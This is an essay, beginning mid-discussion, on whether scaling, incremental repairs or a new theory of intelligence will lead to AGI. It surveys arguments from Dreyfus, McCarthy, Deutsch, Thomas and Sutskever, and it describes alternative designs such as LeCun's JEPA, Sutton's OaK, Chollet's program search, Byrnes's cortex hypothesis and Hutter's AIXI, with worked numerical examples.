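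People also learn from far less text. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day meets about 220 million by the age of twenty, and Chinchilla was trained on roughly 5,000 times as many. When Patel raised this gap, Amodei called it a puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. He suggested that pretraining partly serves the role that evolution played for people, since a network, unlike a brain, starts from random numbers.

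The usual reply to the shortage of data is that models can make their own. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training on what models produce as they act in simulations and in the real world. Developers would need a way to tell good output from bad, or the next model will learn the last one's mistakes. A program can check a proof or run code, but nothing comparable exists for a novel or a plan for a mission to Mars. Amodei has a little doubt about both tasks, though he says that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to others.

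### The cost of computation

With the corrected constants, halving the error above the floor takes about 50 times the computation when model size and data grow in the best proportion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so each halving would take nearly three years without better algorithms.

Sutton's argument assumed that cheaper computation would supply this growth. Cheaper hardware accounts for less than a third of it on a logarithmic scale, going by the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and spending. The rest depends on companies spending ever more, which they can't do indefinitely. Amodei told Patel that if he bought computation expecting $1 trillion in yearly revenue and got $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy.

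Better algorithms ease the problem but also make the scaling view less distinctive. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than 170 times Chinchilla's total.

### Whether the replies are scaling or new methods

Extra computation at the time of use is the easiest reply to count as scaling, at least in its simplest form, where a model answers the same question many times and the majority answer is used. Voting makes a model more reliable at what it can mostly do already, but does not give it an ability it lacks. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. If it answers each question 25 times, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If the model starts at 40%, the majority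 will be right only about 15% of the time.

Long chains of reasoning are different, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason usefully at length. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, called the turn from pretraining to reasoning a paradigm shift. Amodei counts reinforcement learning as more of the same, since his 2017 list allows any objective that can scale. By the definitions used here, the change is incremental because developers kept the network and its pretraining and added a stage with a different objective.

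If this was only scaling, more of the earlier recipe should have worked as well. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made larger, is close to a test of that. Its pretraining error, about 0.876, is lower than the 0.902 of o3, a reasoning model. Yet oaoage reports that GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's index and o3 scores 149. The two models also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a larger pretraining run could not replace the new stage of reinforcement learning. Once that stage existed, developers could scale it too. Amodei says that performance on a wide variety of tasks now rises with the logarithm of the time spent on reinforcement learning, much as it did with pretraining.

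## The case that a new theory of intelligence must come first

Both the scaling view and the repair view assume that current methods are on the path to AGI. Many people who worked on AGI before the present boom would have doubted this. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), most researchers around the AGI conference series, which began in 2006, assumed that general intelligence had features qualitatively different from those of narrow AI, and tried to identify them. People who became interested in AGI after the recent success of neural networks tend to expect that improving those networks step by step will be enough.

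The older view, in its strictest form, is that no series of repairs can succeed until someone has explained what general intelligence is. Several well-known arguments seem to support this view, but most support only the weaker claim that AI still needs a fundamentally new idea.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In the early 1960s, the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) replied that by this definition a man who climbs a tree is making progress towards the moon. The climber is a few metres closer, and a taller tree would get him closer still, but nothing he learns about climbing trees will help him build a rocket. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term that Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*,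 traces to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

The alchemists in Dreyfus's title had an early success when they distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Lead atoms have 82 protons and gold atoms have 79, and no chemical reaction changes that number. An alchemist could have improved his furnace every year without getting any closer to making gold. People did eventually make gold from other metals, but only after physicists understood the atomic nucleus.

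Dreyfus also wrongly predicted where AI would get stuck. He argued that people can keep relevant facts at the edge of their awareness, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity, and that digital computers can do none of these things. He concluded that handling everyday language would require "computers of an entirely different sort", but today's language models handle it on digital computers. He also argued that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do. Papert (1968) made fun of this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

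Still, the programs Dreyfus criticised followed rules that people had written by hand, and nobody got them to handle language by repairing them. Researchers succeeded with networks that learn. So he was right about that approach, although the one that worked required neither a new kind of computer nor a theory of intelligence.

It is hard to tell at the time whether a success is a first step. Mitchell notes that people described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards something much more general. Deep Blue's methods led mainly to better chess programs, whereas GPT-3's successors write software. An early success is weak evidence that a method leads further. Suppose someone gives a method a 20% chance of leading to AGI, and thinks it has a 90% chance of passing an early test if it does lead there and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If the method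 passes, their 20% estimate should rise to only about 27%.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) that most AI researchers believed human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would arrive. In an earlier set of slides, he had given the timeline as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" (McCarthy, 2004). He did not think bigger neural networks or computers a thousand times faster would be enough.

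His reason was that a program's abilities matched the intellectual mechanisms its designers understood well enough to write down. If people did a task better than a program, or the program needed far more computation to keep up, the designers had not understood how to do the task efficiently. His example was the board game Go, which programs still played very badly in 2007. Human players divide the board into regions, analyse each one, and then consider how they interact, and nobody had managed to program this. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI.

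In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its designers trained neural networks on human games and on games the program played against itself, and combined the networks with search. They had not worked out how people divide up the board. McCarthy's link between what designers understand and what programs can do holds for programs people write line by line, but not for trained networks.

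In the 2004 slides, McCarthy favoured logic partly because success by that route would bring understanding, but he conceded that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without it. AlphaGo needed far more games and computation than any human player. That is a good reason to want a theory, since it might let AI systems learn with much less of both, but it doesn't show that people can't build AGI without one.

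### Explanations that nobody can specify in advance

The physicist David Deutsch gives the clearest version of the theory-first view. In *Creative blocks* (2012), he argued that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought the field had made no progress towards it in six decades, because human brains have a distinctive capacity that nobody can specify the way programmers specify everything else.

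Someone who wants a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can list the correct outputs. But if they want a program to produce a new explanation of dark matter, listing the acceptable explanations would mean doing the creative work themselves, and none of the program's answers would be new. Deutsch concluded that programmers would first have to understand how people create explanations. io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* reports that he looked to philosophers for help.

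Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, follows Popper's account of how knowledge grows, and holds that people use evidence only to test theories, not to derive them. Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, but he was not surprised when one began with 20, because he knew how calendars work. A program that only extended the pattern would have wrongly predicted another 19.

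One reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Creative blocks* answered that creativity must involve some kind of search, so the field needs better search and learning algorithms. This also suggests a way around the dark matter problem, by giving the program a test for acceptable answers instead of a list of them. AI systems have found new mathematical proofs this way. Deutsch's supporters can fairly say that no automatic checker exists for explanations in physics, where judging a new idea may take as much insight as having it.

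But neural networks often learn abilities that people could not specify, such as the grammar that language models pick up in pretraining. Deutsch needs a further reason to think that making explanations differs from all of these abilities.

His claim of no progress is also hard to assess. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, another LessWrong thread, a reader offered probabilistic graphical models as a counterexample. These are networks of variables with probabilities attached to the links. Deutsch could reply that a system either can create explanations or cannot, so a program that cannot is no closer to general intelligence, however useful it is. If so, "no progress" follows from how he defines the goal, and would still be true the day before someone succeeded.

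### Errors that training cannot reach

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) applies the ideas of Popper and Deutsch to modern language models and argues that a lack of theory, rather than a lack of data or scale, limits progress towards AGI. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, and AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve such knowledge without limit.

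Thomas's central argument is that a system's design limits the hypotheses it can represent. When developers choose a network's architecture, token vocabulary and maximum text length, they fix a family of possible models, one for each setting of the parameters. Pretraining, tuning and reinforcement learning all choose a member of this family. Extra computation at the time of use changes only how the system draws answers from that member. Thomas calls an error unreachable if no member of the family can avoid it, and more training will never remove such an error.

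A small example shows what he means. Suppose the true rule is y = x², the data are the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the model can only draw straight lines. The best line is flat, at a height of 2/3, and its average squared error is 2/9. Collecting each point a million times would not reduce this error, but allowing the model to use x² would eliminate it.

Thomas worries most about errors over cause and effect. Suppose half of all days are stormy, and a barometer reads low on 90% of stormy days and 10% of the others. Then 90% of days with a low reading are stormy. A world in which low readings *caused* storms could produce the same records. The two worlds differ only when someone interferes. If someone pushes the needle down by hand every day, 50% of days will be stormy in our world and 90% in the other. A system with only the records and no prior assumptions about causes cannot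 tell which world it is in.

This is a well-established result in statistics, but it applies only partly to language models. Human writing is full of reports of what happened when people interfered with things, including reports that tapping a barometer does not bring rain. An AI agent can also experiment by running code, changing it and running it again. Thomas answers a related point by arguing that when a model seems to discover something in conversation, the human is often supplying the guesses and criticism, and that people then publish the conversations that went well. His argument is less convincing for an agent that works alone for hours on a problem with a checkable result.

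A bigger difficulty with using the argument against incremental progress is that it shows, at most, that training alone will not produce AGI. Thomas accepts that developers can enlarge the family of models, for example by adding an external memory or allowing longer texts. Those changes are repairs, and even a small repair, adding x² to the straight-line model, made an unreachable error disappear. Thomas would answer that a general intelligence has to be able to revise its own hypotheses without an engineer, but he gives no reason why a series of repairs could not produce a system that does this.

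### The student who practised for 100 hours

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, reaches a similar conclusion from the behaviour of models. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise dramatically worse than people. In his example, a programmer asks a model that does very well on hard tests to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first.

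Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme version of the first. He suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the public tests, which would help explain why models do better on tests than in practical use.

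Amodei's suggestion about training data, that evolution has already done part of people's learning, could explain this gap too. Sutskever accepts it for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Since people learn these well too, he thinks they must have a better general way of learning, which proves that one is possible. This doesn't necessarily follow, because people may learn mathematics with older abilities that evolved for language or navigation. Sutskever also acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the human way of learning harder to copy.

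He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He describes the years from about 2012 to 2020 as AI's age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 as its age of scaling. He does not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Unlike McCarthy, he was willing to estimate a date, and he expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

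Sutskever fits only loosely on the theory-first side, though people often cite him there. He says that a lot depends on understanding reliable generalisation, but he also has great confidence in neural networks, and he describes the earlier age of research as a time when people tinkered until something interesting happened. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can judge how large a change that principle would be.

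### Why small improvements can stop short

All of these arguments allow that a method may keep improving and still have a ceiling. Imagine ten designs in a row, each of which differs from its neighbours by a single change. They score as follows on some test:

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 25 | 45 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |

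Researchers start at design 1, make one change at a time, and keep a change only if the score goes up. They stop at design 4, which scores 60, because both neighbouring designs score lower. Mathematicians call such a design a local optimum. Design 10 would score 100, but to reach it one change at a time, they would have to pass through four designs worse than design 4. They could not have known from the results that they would get stuck while the score was rising from 10 to 45.

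Researchers could also make several changes at once, but there are many possible combinations. Suppose a design has 20 changeable parts, and a better design requires changing five particular parts together. There are only 20 single parts to test, but 15,504 sets of five. A good theory could tell the researchers which five to try.

The usual objection is that real designs can vary in many more ways than a row of ten, so there is nearly always some change that improves them. If each of 20 possible changes had an independent 50% chance of making a design worse, all 20 would do so for only about one design in a million. But 50% is too optimistic for a mature method, because researchers have already made the changes that obviously help. If the chance is 90%, all 20 changes would make things worse for about 12% of designs.

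Researchers also don't have to follow the rule in the example. They can work for years on a design that is worse than the best one available, as Whittle did with the jet engine. The scores also change as computers improve. Sutskever told Patel that people in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to show convincingly that they worked. He also pointed out that testing a new idea can take little computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 image recogniser that began the deep learning boom, was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

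The local-optimum argument is a real problem for the view that small repairs *must* be enough. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a theory has to come first, because researchers could reach a better optimum by luck, by starting from a different place, or by trying many strange designs on small computers.

### What people built before they understood it

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a theory, which is enough to refute the strictest version of the theory-first view. Thomas says that evolution creates knowledge, such as the information in DNA, but that this knowledge is not explanatory and evolution is not intelligent. That seems right, and it makes the example more awkward for him, because a process that creates no explanations produced people who can.

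A more modest version is still defensible, that *engineers* will not get there in a reasonable time without a theory. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and tried out an enormous number of animals. It may also have been very lucky. Anyone who wonders how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve, so we can infer little from its evolution here about how often it happens. On the other hand, AI developers search far more efficiently than evolution did. Their training procedure calculates which way to adjust every parameter at once, while evolution had to wait for useful mutations.

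The steam engine is the standard example of engineering that came before theory. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, when steam was already driving mills, ships and trains. Nobody needed a theory of heat to build Newcomen's engine, but it did depend on scientists' discovery in the previous century that the atmosphere exerts pressure. When steam condensed under the piston, the air pushed the piston down.

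Theory did matter later, when Carnot's work led to the result that no engine can turn more than 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the steam is at 100°C and the condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 16%, however good the valves are. With steam at 600°C, it is about 64%. An engineer who knew this could see that a low-temperature engine's efficiency was limited, and what to change to raise the limit. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s. Even so, his first design was unworkable, and he spent several years altering it.

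Supporters of the theory-first view can reply that intelligence may be more like turning lead into gold, where centuries of practical work failed. Neither analogy proves much, but the steam engine seems the better comparison because evolution has already produced general intelligence at least once by trial and error.

### How good a theory would have to be

Even if AGI requires a theory, someone has to be able to recognise it. Universal AI, the ideal agent described earlier, falls short because engineers cannot get a workable design from it. But nobody can show that a new theory does better until someone has used it to build AGI. Until then, a critic can dismiss any system for lacking the theory and any theory for not being deep enough.

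Supporters have tried to make their claims testable. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), written by a lawyer, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. It argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others, so neither scaling nor any single new architecture will produce AGI. Bakshi makes five predictions, and for each he names a family of tests and a result that would prove him wrong. This improves on an open-ended demand for a theory. But a list of requirements does not explain how to meet them, and if the predictions came true, they would show that current methods fall short without showing that a theory has to come first. Thomas acknowledges a similar gap, saying that he offers definitions and principles for a future theory, not the theory itself.

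Deutsch rejects testing AGI the way engineers test software. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* covers his response to a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed for a future model. Deutsch said that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that people recognise one another as general intelligences by their stories.

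That may be a good account of what it is to be a person, but AGI, as the term is used here, depends on what a system can learn and do. If a system without Deutsch's missing capacity could learn and do nearly everything people can, including finding new explanations in physics, it would be AGI whether or not anyone understood it. If the capacity is necessary, systems without it should keep failing at some of those tasks, and researchers can check whether they do.

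## What the proposed replacements for today's methods consist of

Deutsch and Thomas describe what a general intelligence would have to do, but neither offers a design for one. Other critics of current methods, including Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and the AI researcher François Chollet, each propose a specific method to build. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the human brain already runs the right algorithm and that somebody will work out what it is. In 2000, before current methods existed, Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, defined an ideal agent mathematically, and some people see his definition as the theory the field lacks.

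### LeCun: predicting a summary of the world

LeCun's main complaint is that machines learn about the physical world far too slowly. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he said a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems needed millions of labelled examples and millions of practice runs in simulation, and still drove less reliably. He made much the same comparison in Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world.

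He thinks the teenager learns quickly because years of watching have already given them a world model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, that comes to 115 trillion bytes, about as much as 30 trillion tokens of text. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the figure overstates how much there is to learn from it, but it suggests that video could ease the shortage of human text.

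Developers can't train a network on video in quite the way they train one on text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network could instead output a single best guess, but that guess will be a blur. If a leaf is equally likely to move one centimetre left or one centimetre right, the guess with the lowest average squared error is that it will stay where it is, which never happens. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to pursue his proposal, says generative methods work poorly on sensor data because of this unpredictability.

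LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each video frame into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor network takes the current embedding and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. Training adjusts both networks together, so the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of a leaf.

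The simplest complete version comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun among them. Training minimises this loss:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

z is the embedding of the frame that came next and ẑ is the predicted embedding, so the first term is the squared distance between them. If this were the only term, the encoder could give every frame the same embedding, and the prediction would always be right even though the system had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and the second term prevents it. SIGReg takes a batch of embeddings (Z), measures them along 1,024 random directions, and adds a penalty if the values along a direction don't form a bell curve. Identical embeddings would form a spike, which is very far from a bell curve. The constant λ, usually 0.1, sets the weight of this penalty.

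To act, the system embeds a picture of the goal and uses the predictor to test sequences of actions. It picks the sequence whose final predicted embedding is closest to the goal's, carries out the first few actions, then takes a new observation and plans again, all without anyone supplying rewards or labels.

This system keeps many current methods. Both of its networks are transformers, and they learn from recorded data by gradually adjusting their parameters, as a language model does. It has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. Its training objective is new, and it chooses actions in a new way, by searching through their predicted consequences. These two changes make it a paradigm shift by the definition used here, although LeCun's full plan from 2022 is larger. That plan has six modules, including a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up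 the others for each task. Meta AI said at the time that researchers had yet to work out how to train the configurator.

### What LeCun's approach can do so far

In robotics, *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports that an earlier and larger system, V-JEPA 2, could handle objects without training on the particular task, after learning from a modest amount of robot data. But V-JEPA 2 planned slowly because it had to search through action sequences before each move.

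*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, again including LeCun, 2026), the newest major result, stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes its predictions down as subgoals. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts with a single-level model and in 73% with three levels. The upper levels retained the robot's location but lost the position of its legs, the sort of abstraction LeCun had predicted in 2022. On tasks that involved pushing or lifting objects, however, the upper levels lost very little detail.

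The method failed in a new way when Zhang and colleagues trained it on varied videos of real robots. The background differed from one video to the next but hardly changed within each, so it was easy to predict. The encoder kept the background and discarded the robot arm, which made the plans useless. SIGReg did not prevent this, because embeddings of many different rooms can form a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a third term to the loss, which trains the encoder so that the action between two successive frames can be predicted from their embeddings. They compared the resulting plans with recordings of human operators but had not yet tried them on a physical robot.

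Other researchers are already repairing other parts. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) made H-JEPA's planning 10 to 19 times faster on long tasks, but it didn't change the world model, and in one setting where that model was wrong, every planner failed almost every time. Researchers also disagree about SIGReg. In *LeJEPA* (2025), LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that bell-curve embeddings give the best worst-case results when the later tasks are unknown. Das and Chaudhari reply in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) that this target conflicts with the other part of the loss and that SIGReg doesn't reach it in practice. Their looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Researchers were therefore revising LeCun's repair for collapse a year after he proposed it, as Arthur's account of radical inventions would lead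 one to expect.

None of this is close to AGI. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* that LeCun and Balestriero also say they have shown that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if they are right, that is only one part of what AGI would need, and language models can write software while no JEPA can. LeCun has money to continue because his company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). But the forecasting company FutureSearch writes that he has indicated there may be no product for about five years.

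Researchers also disagree about whether language models lack world models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that LeCun confuses what a model outputs with what it represents. Researchers who trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello found that its internal activity encoded the position of the pieces. On this view, JEPA is at the far end of a spectrum that language models are already on. But the evidence is mixed. 虎嗅网 describes a 2024 study in which a model trained on directions for New York taxis gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make detours, as if its map of the city was wrong. The same article quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" has come to stand for everything existing AI lacks. She adds that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

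### Sutton: learning all the time from experience

Sutton wants an agent that never stops learning. He objects to the frozen parameters that make the bookkeeping model forget, and to the human data that developers train it on. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model has no goal in the world and gets no feedback from the world about whether an action was right.

His design for one, which he presented in 2025, is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the kitchen". The agent keeps building new options and new knowledge in a cycle of five steps. A household robot could go through it like this:

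1. The robot constructs a feature, meaning a signal computed from what it senses, that happens to be high when the kettle is hot.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature high without giving up too much reward on the way.
3. By trial and error it learns an option that does this.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect before then.
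5. It plans with these models, so it can consider "heat the kettle, then fetch a cup" without simulating thousands of small arm movements.

OaK keeps the features that prove useful for planning, and the robot can build further features from them. No engineer has to choose the subtasks. OaK also gives every learned weight its own learning speed, which it adjusts during learning. Weights that hold settled knowledge can then change slowly while others change quickly, so learning something new need not erase what the robot already knows.

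OaK keeps reinforcement learning and can use neural networks for each of its parts. But it drops pretraining on human text and the division between training and use, so by the definition used here it departs further from current methods than JEPA does.

The main evidence for Sutton's general approach is old. *Shots on Goal*, a survey of proposed paths to AGI, cites DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero as signs that an agent can learn a great deal by pursuing reward. But AlphaZero was given the exact rules of its games and could play millions of them, whereas OaK's agent would have to learn the rules of its world while acting in it. *Shots on Goal* also lists the usual problems with reward. Designers may specify the wrong one, and an agent that is rarely rewarded has trouble telling which of its actions earned the reward.

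OaK as a whole was still a plan when Sutton presented it, and he said that it needed networks that can learn reliably for as long as they run, which ordinary networks can't do. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. The networks got about 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, which is about what a far simpler linear model scores. They had lost the ability to learn, which is a separate problem from forgetting what they had already learned. The researchers prevented this loss by continually resetting a very small share of the network's least-used units.

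This is a small repair to an ordinary neural network and doesn't require OaK. A developer could use it in a language model whose parameters keep changing after release. Several of Sutton's other ideas could be used the same way, so companies could adopt much of what he wants without giving up pretraining. The resulting model might retain the suppliers' date formats, though Sutton would probably still consider this approach a mistake.

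### Chollet: learning new skills from very little

Chollet's objection is that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough practice data, or by writing the skill into the program, so a high score may reveal little about the system's intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified form of his formula is:

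intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution goes beyond what the training examples reveal. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full formula also assigns different values to tasks and accounts for the different ways of teaching them.

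Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience worth 1.0 and the second needs 0.1. Chollet's formula gives the first a score of 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5 and the second a score of 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The second therefore counts as four times as intelligent, although an ordinary benchmark would score them equally.

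Chollet measures these quantities by the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so the formula is mostly a guide to designing tests. In his own test, ARC, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

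He favours program search, in which the system looks for a short program, such as "find the largest shape, reflect it, and colour it red", that turns every example input into the right output. The search is difficult because 50 basic operations allow about 39 trillion eight-step programs (50^8). If a neural network can narrow each step to the five most promising operations, fewer than 400,000 remain. The system can also save useful pieces of programs in a library. If it saved both halves of the eight-step program from earlier puzzles, it only has to put them together.

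Chollet keeps neural networks but limits them to guiding the search for a program that solves the task. A program inferred from three examples can be exactly right, which is very hard for a network that learns by small adjustments to its parameters.

DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, showed that this works in small domains. It alternated between solving problems and enlarging its library, and rediscovered some basic laws of physics from examples. *Shots on Goal* notes that outside such domains, the number of possible programs is still a problem, and so is converting raw images into symbols that a program can use.

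The approach has since begun to merge with the one Chollet criticises. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle, then selected among them by how well they reproduced the examples. This is program search guided by a language model. Language models that write and run code now routinely do something similar, and their scores on ARC have risen a great deal.

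Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*), partly because he thought language models had drawn attention away from everything else. He was criticizing where the industry put its effort, which doesn't rule out a language model as one part of the solution.

### Byrnes: one algorithm in the cortex

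Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating people. To teach a model to run a restaurant, developers might collect records from many successful restaurants or build a simulated one for practice. A person who opens a restaurant works things out along the way, without either. In 2025, his example of something AI could not do was to found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

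His explanation is that people have a better learning algorithm. He claims that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything by the same fairly simple procedure in every region. Older structures underneath supply drives such as hunger and curiosity, which serve as the reward. He guesses that if someone discovered the procedure, a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train and run a system as capable as a person.

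There is some evidence that the cortex is this flexible. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the region that normally handles sound, and cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual region do. The genome is also too small to hold a wiring diagram of the cortex. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each storing two bits, while the cortex has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit per connection would require a genome about 16,000 times larger.

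The genome's small size is a good argument that the cortex has to learn most of its wiring, but a weaker one that its learning algorithm is simple. The genome could hold 775 megabytes, which is enough for a very long program. Current methods also have simple learning algorithms. The core of LeJEPA takes fewer than 50 lines of code, and a basic transformer isn't much longer. So a small genome is equally compatible with a cortex that does roughly what transformers do, perhaps more efficiently. In that case, the main things AI lacks may be the drives and instincts that older brain structures supply, and developers could give a language model something similar.

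Byrnes replies that if anyone understood the cortex properly, they could simulate it, and the simulation could invent new fields of science and run large companies, as people do. He is right that no simulation of the cortex does this, but that doesn't show whether researchers are missing the algorithm itself or many details around it.

Byrnes's proposal is hard to assess technically because nobody knows the learning algorithm at its center. He keeps the general idea of an agent that builds a predictive model and learns from reward, but he expects the rest to differ from today's methods, including the learning algorithm and the reliance on human text. The brain is evidence that some physical process can learn as well as humans do, and Byrnes expects that process to arrive suddenly once researchers understand it.

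### Hutter: a complete theory that no computer can run

Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, considers every computable world it might be in. Hutter wanted to know what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computation. He published AIXI long before current methods existed, so it was not a response to their failures.

In 2007 he and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence:

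Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

An environment is a world together with a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of V(π, μ) over all environments. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

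Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns 0.9 in the first and nothing in the others scores 0.45. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores 0.525, so it counts as more intelligent, although the specialist does better in the simplest environment.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with the weights in the formula and changes them as it learns. Suppose one possible world takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13. AIXI initially treats the simpler world as eight times as likely. It then makes four observations, each of which had a probability of one half in the simpler world and was certain in the other. This multiplies the odds in favour of the second world by 16, so AIXI now treats it as twice as likely as the first. Because AIXI maximises long-term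 reward, it explores only when what it learns is likely to increase its reward later.

No computer can do this. To find the shortest program that simulates a world, AIXI would have to determine which shorter programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. People have built approximations, including one that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, which learned simple games such as a simplified Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of computation to become steadily more intelligent.

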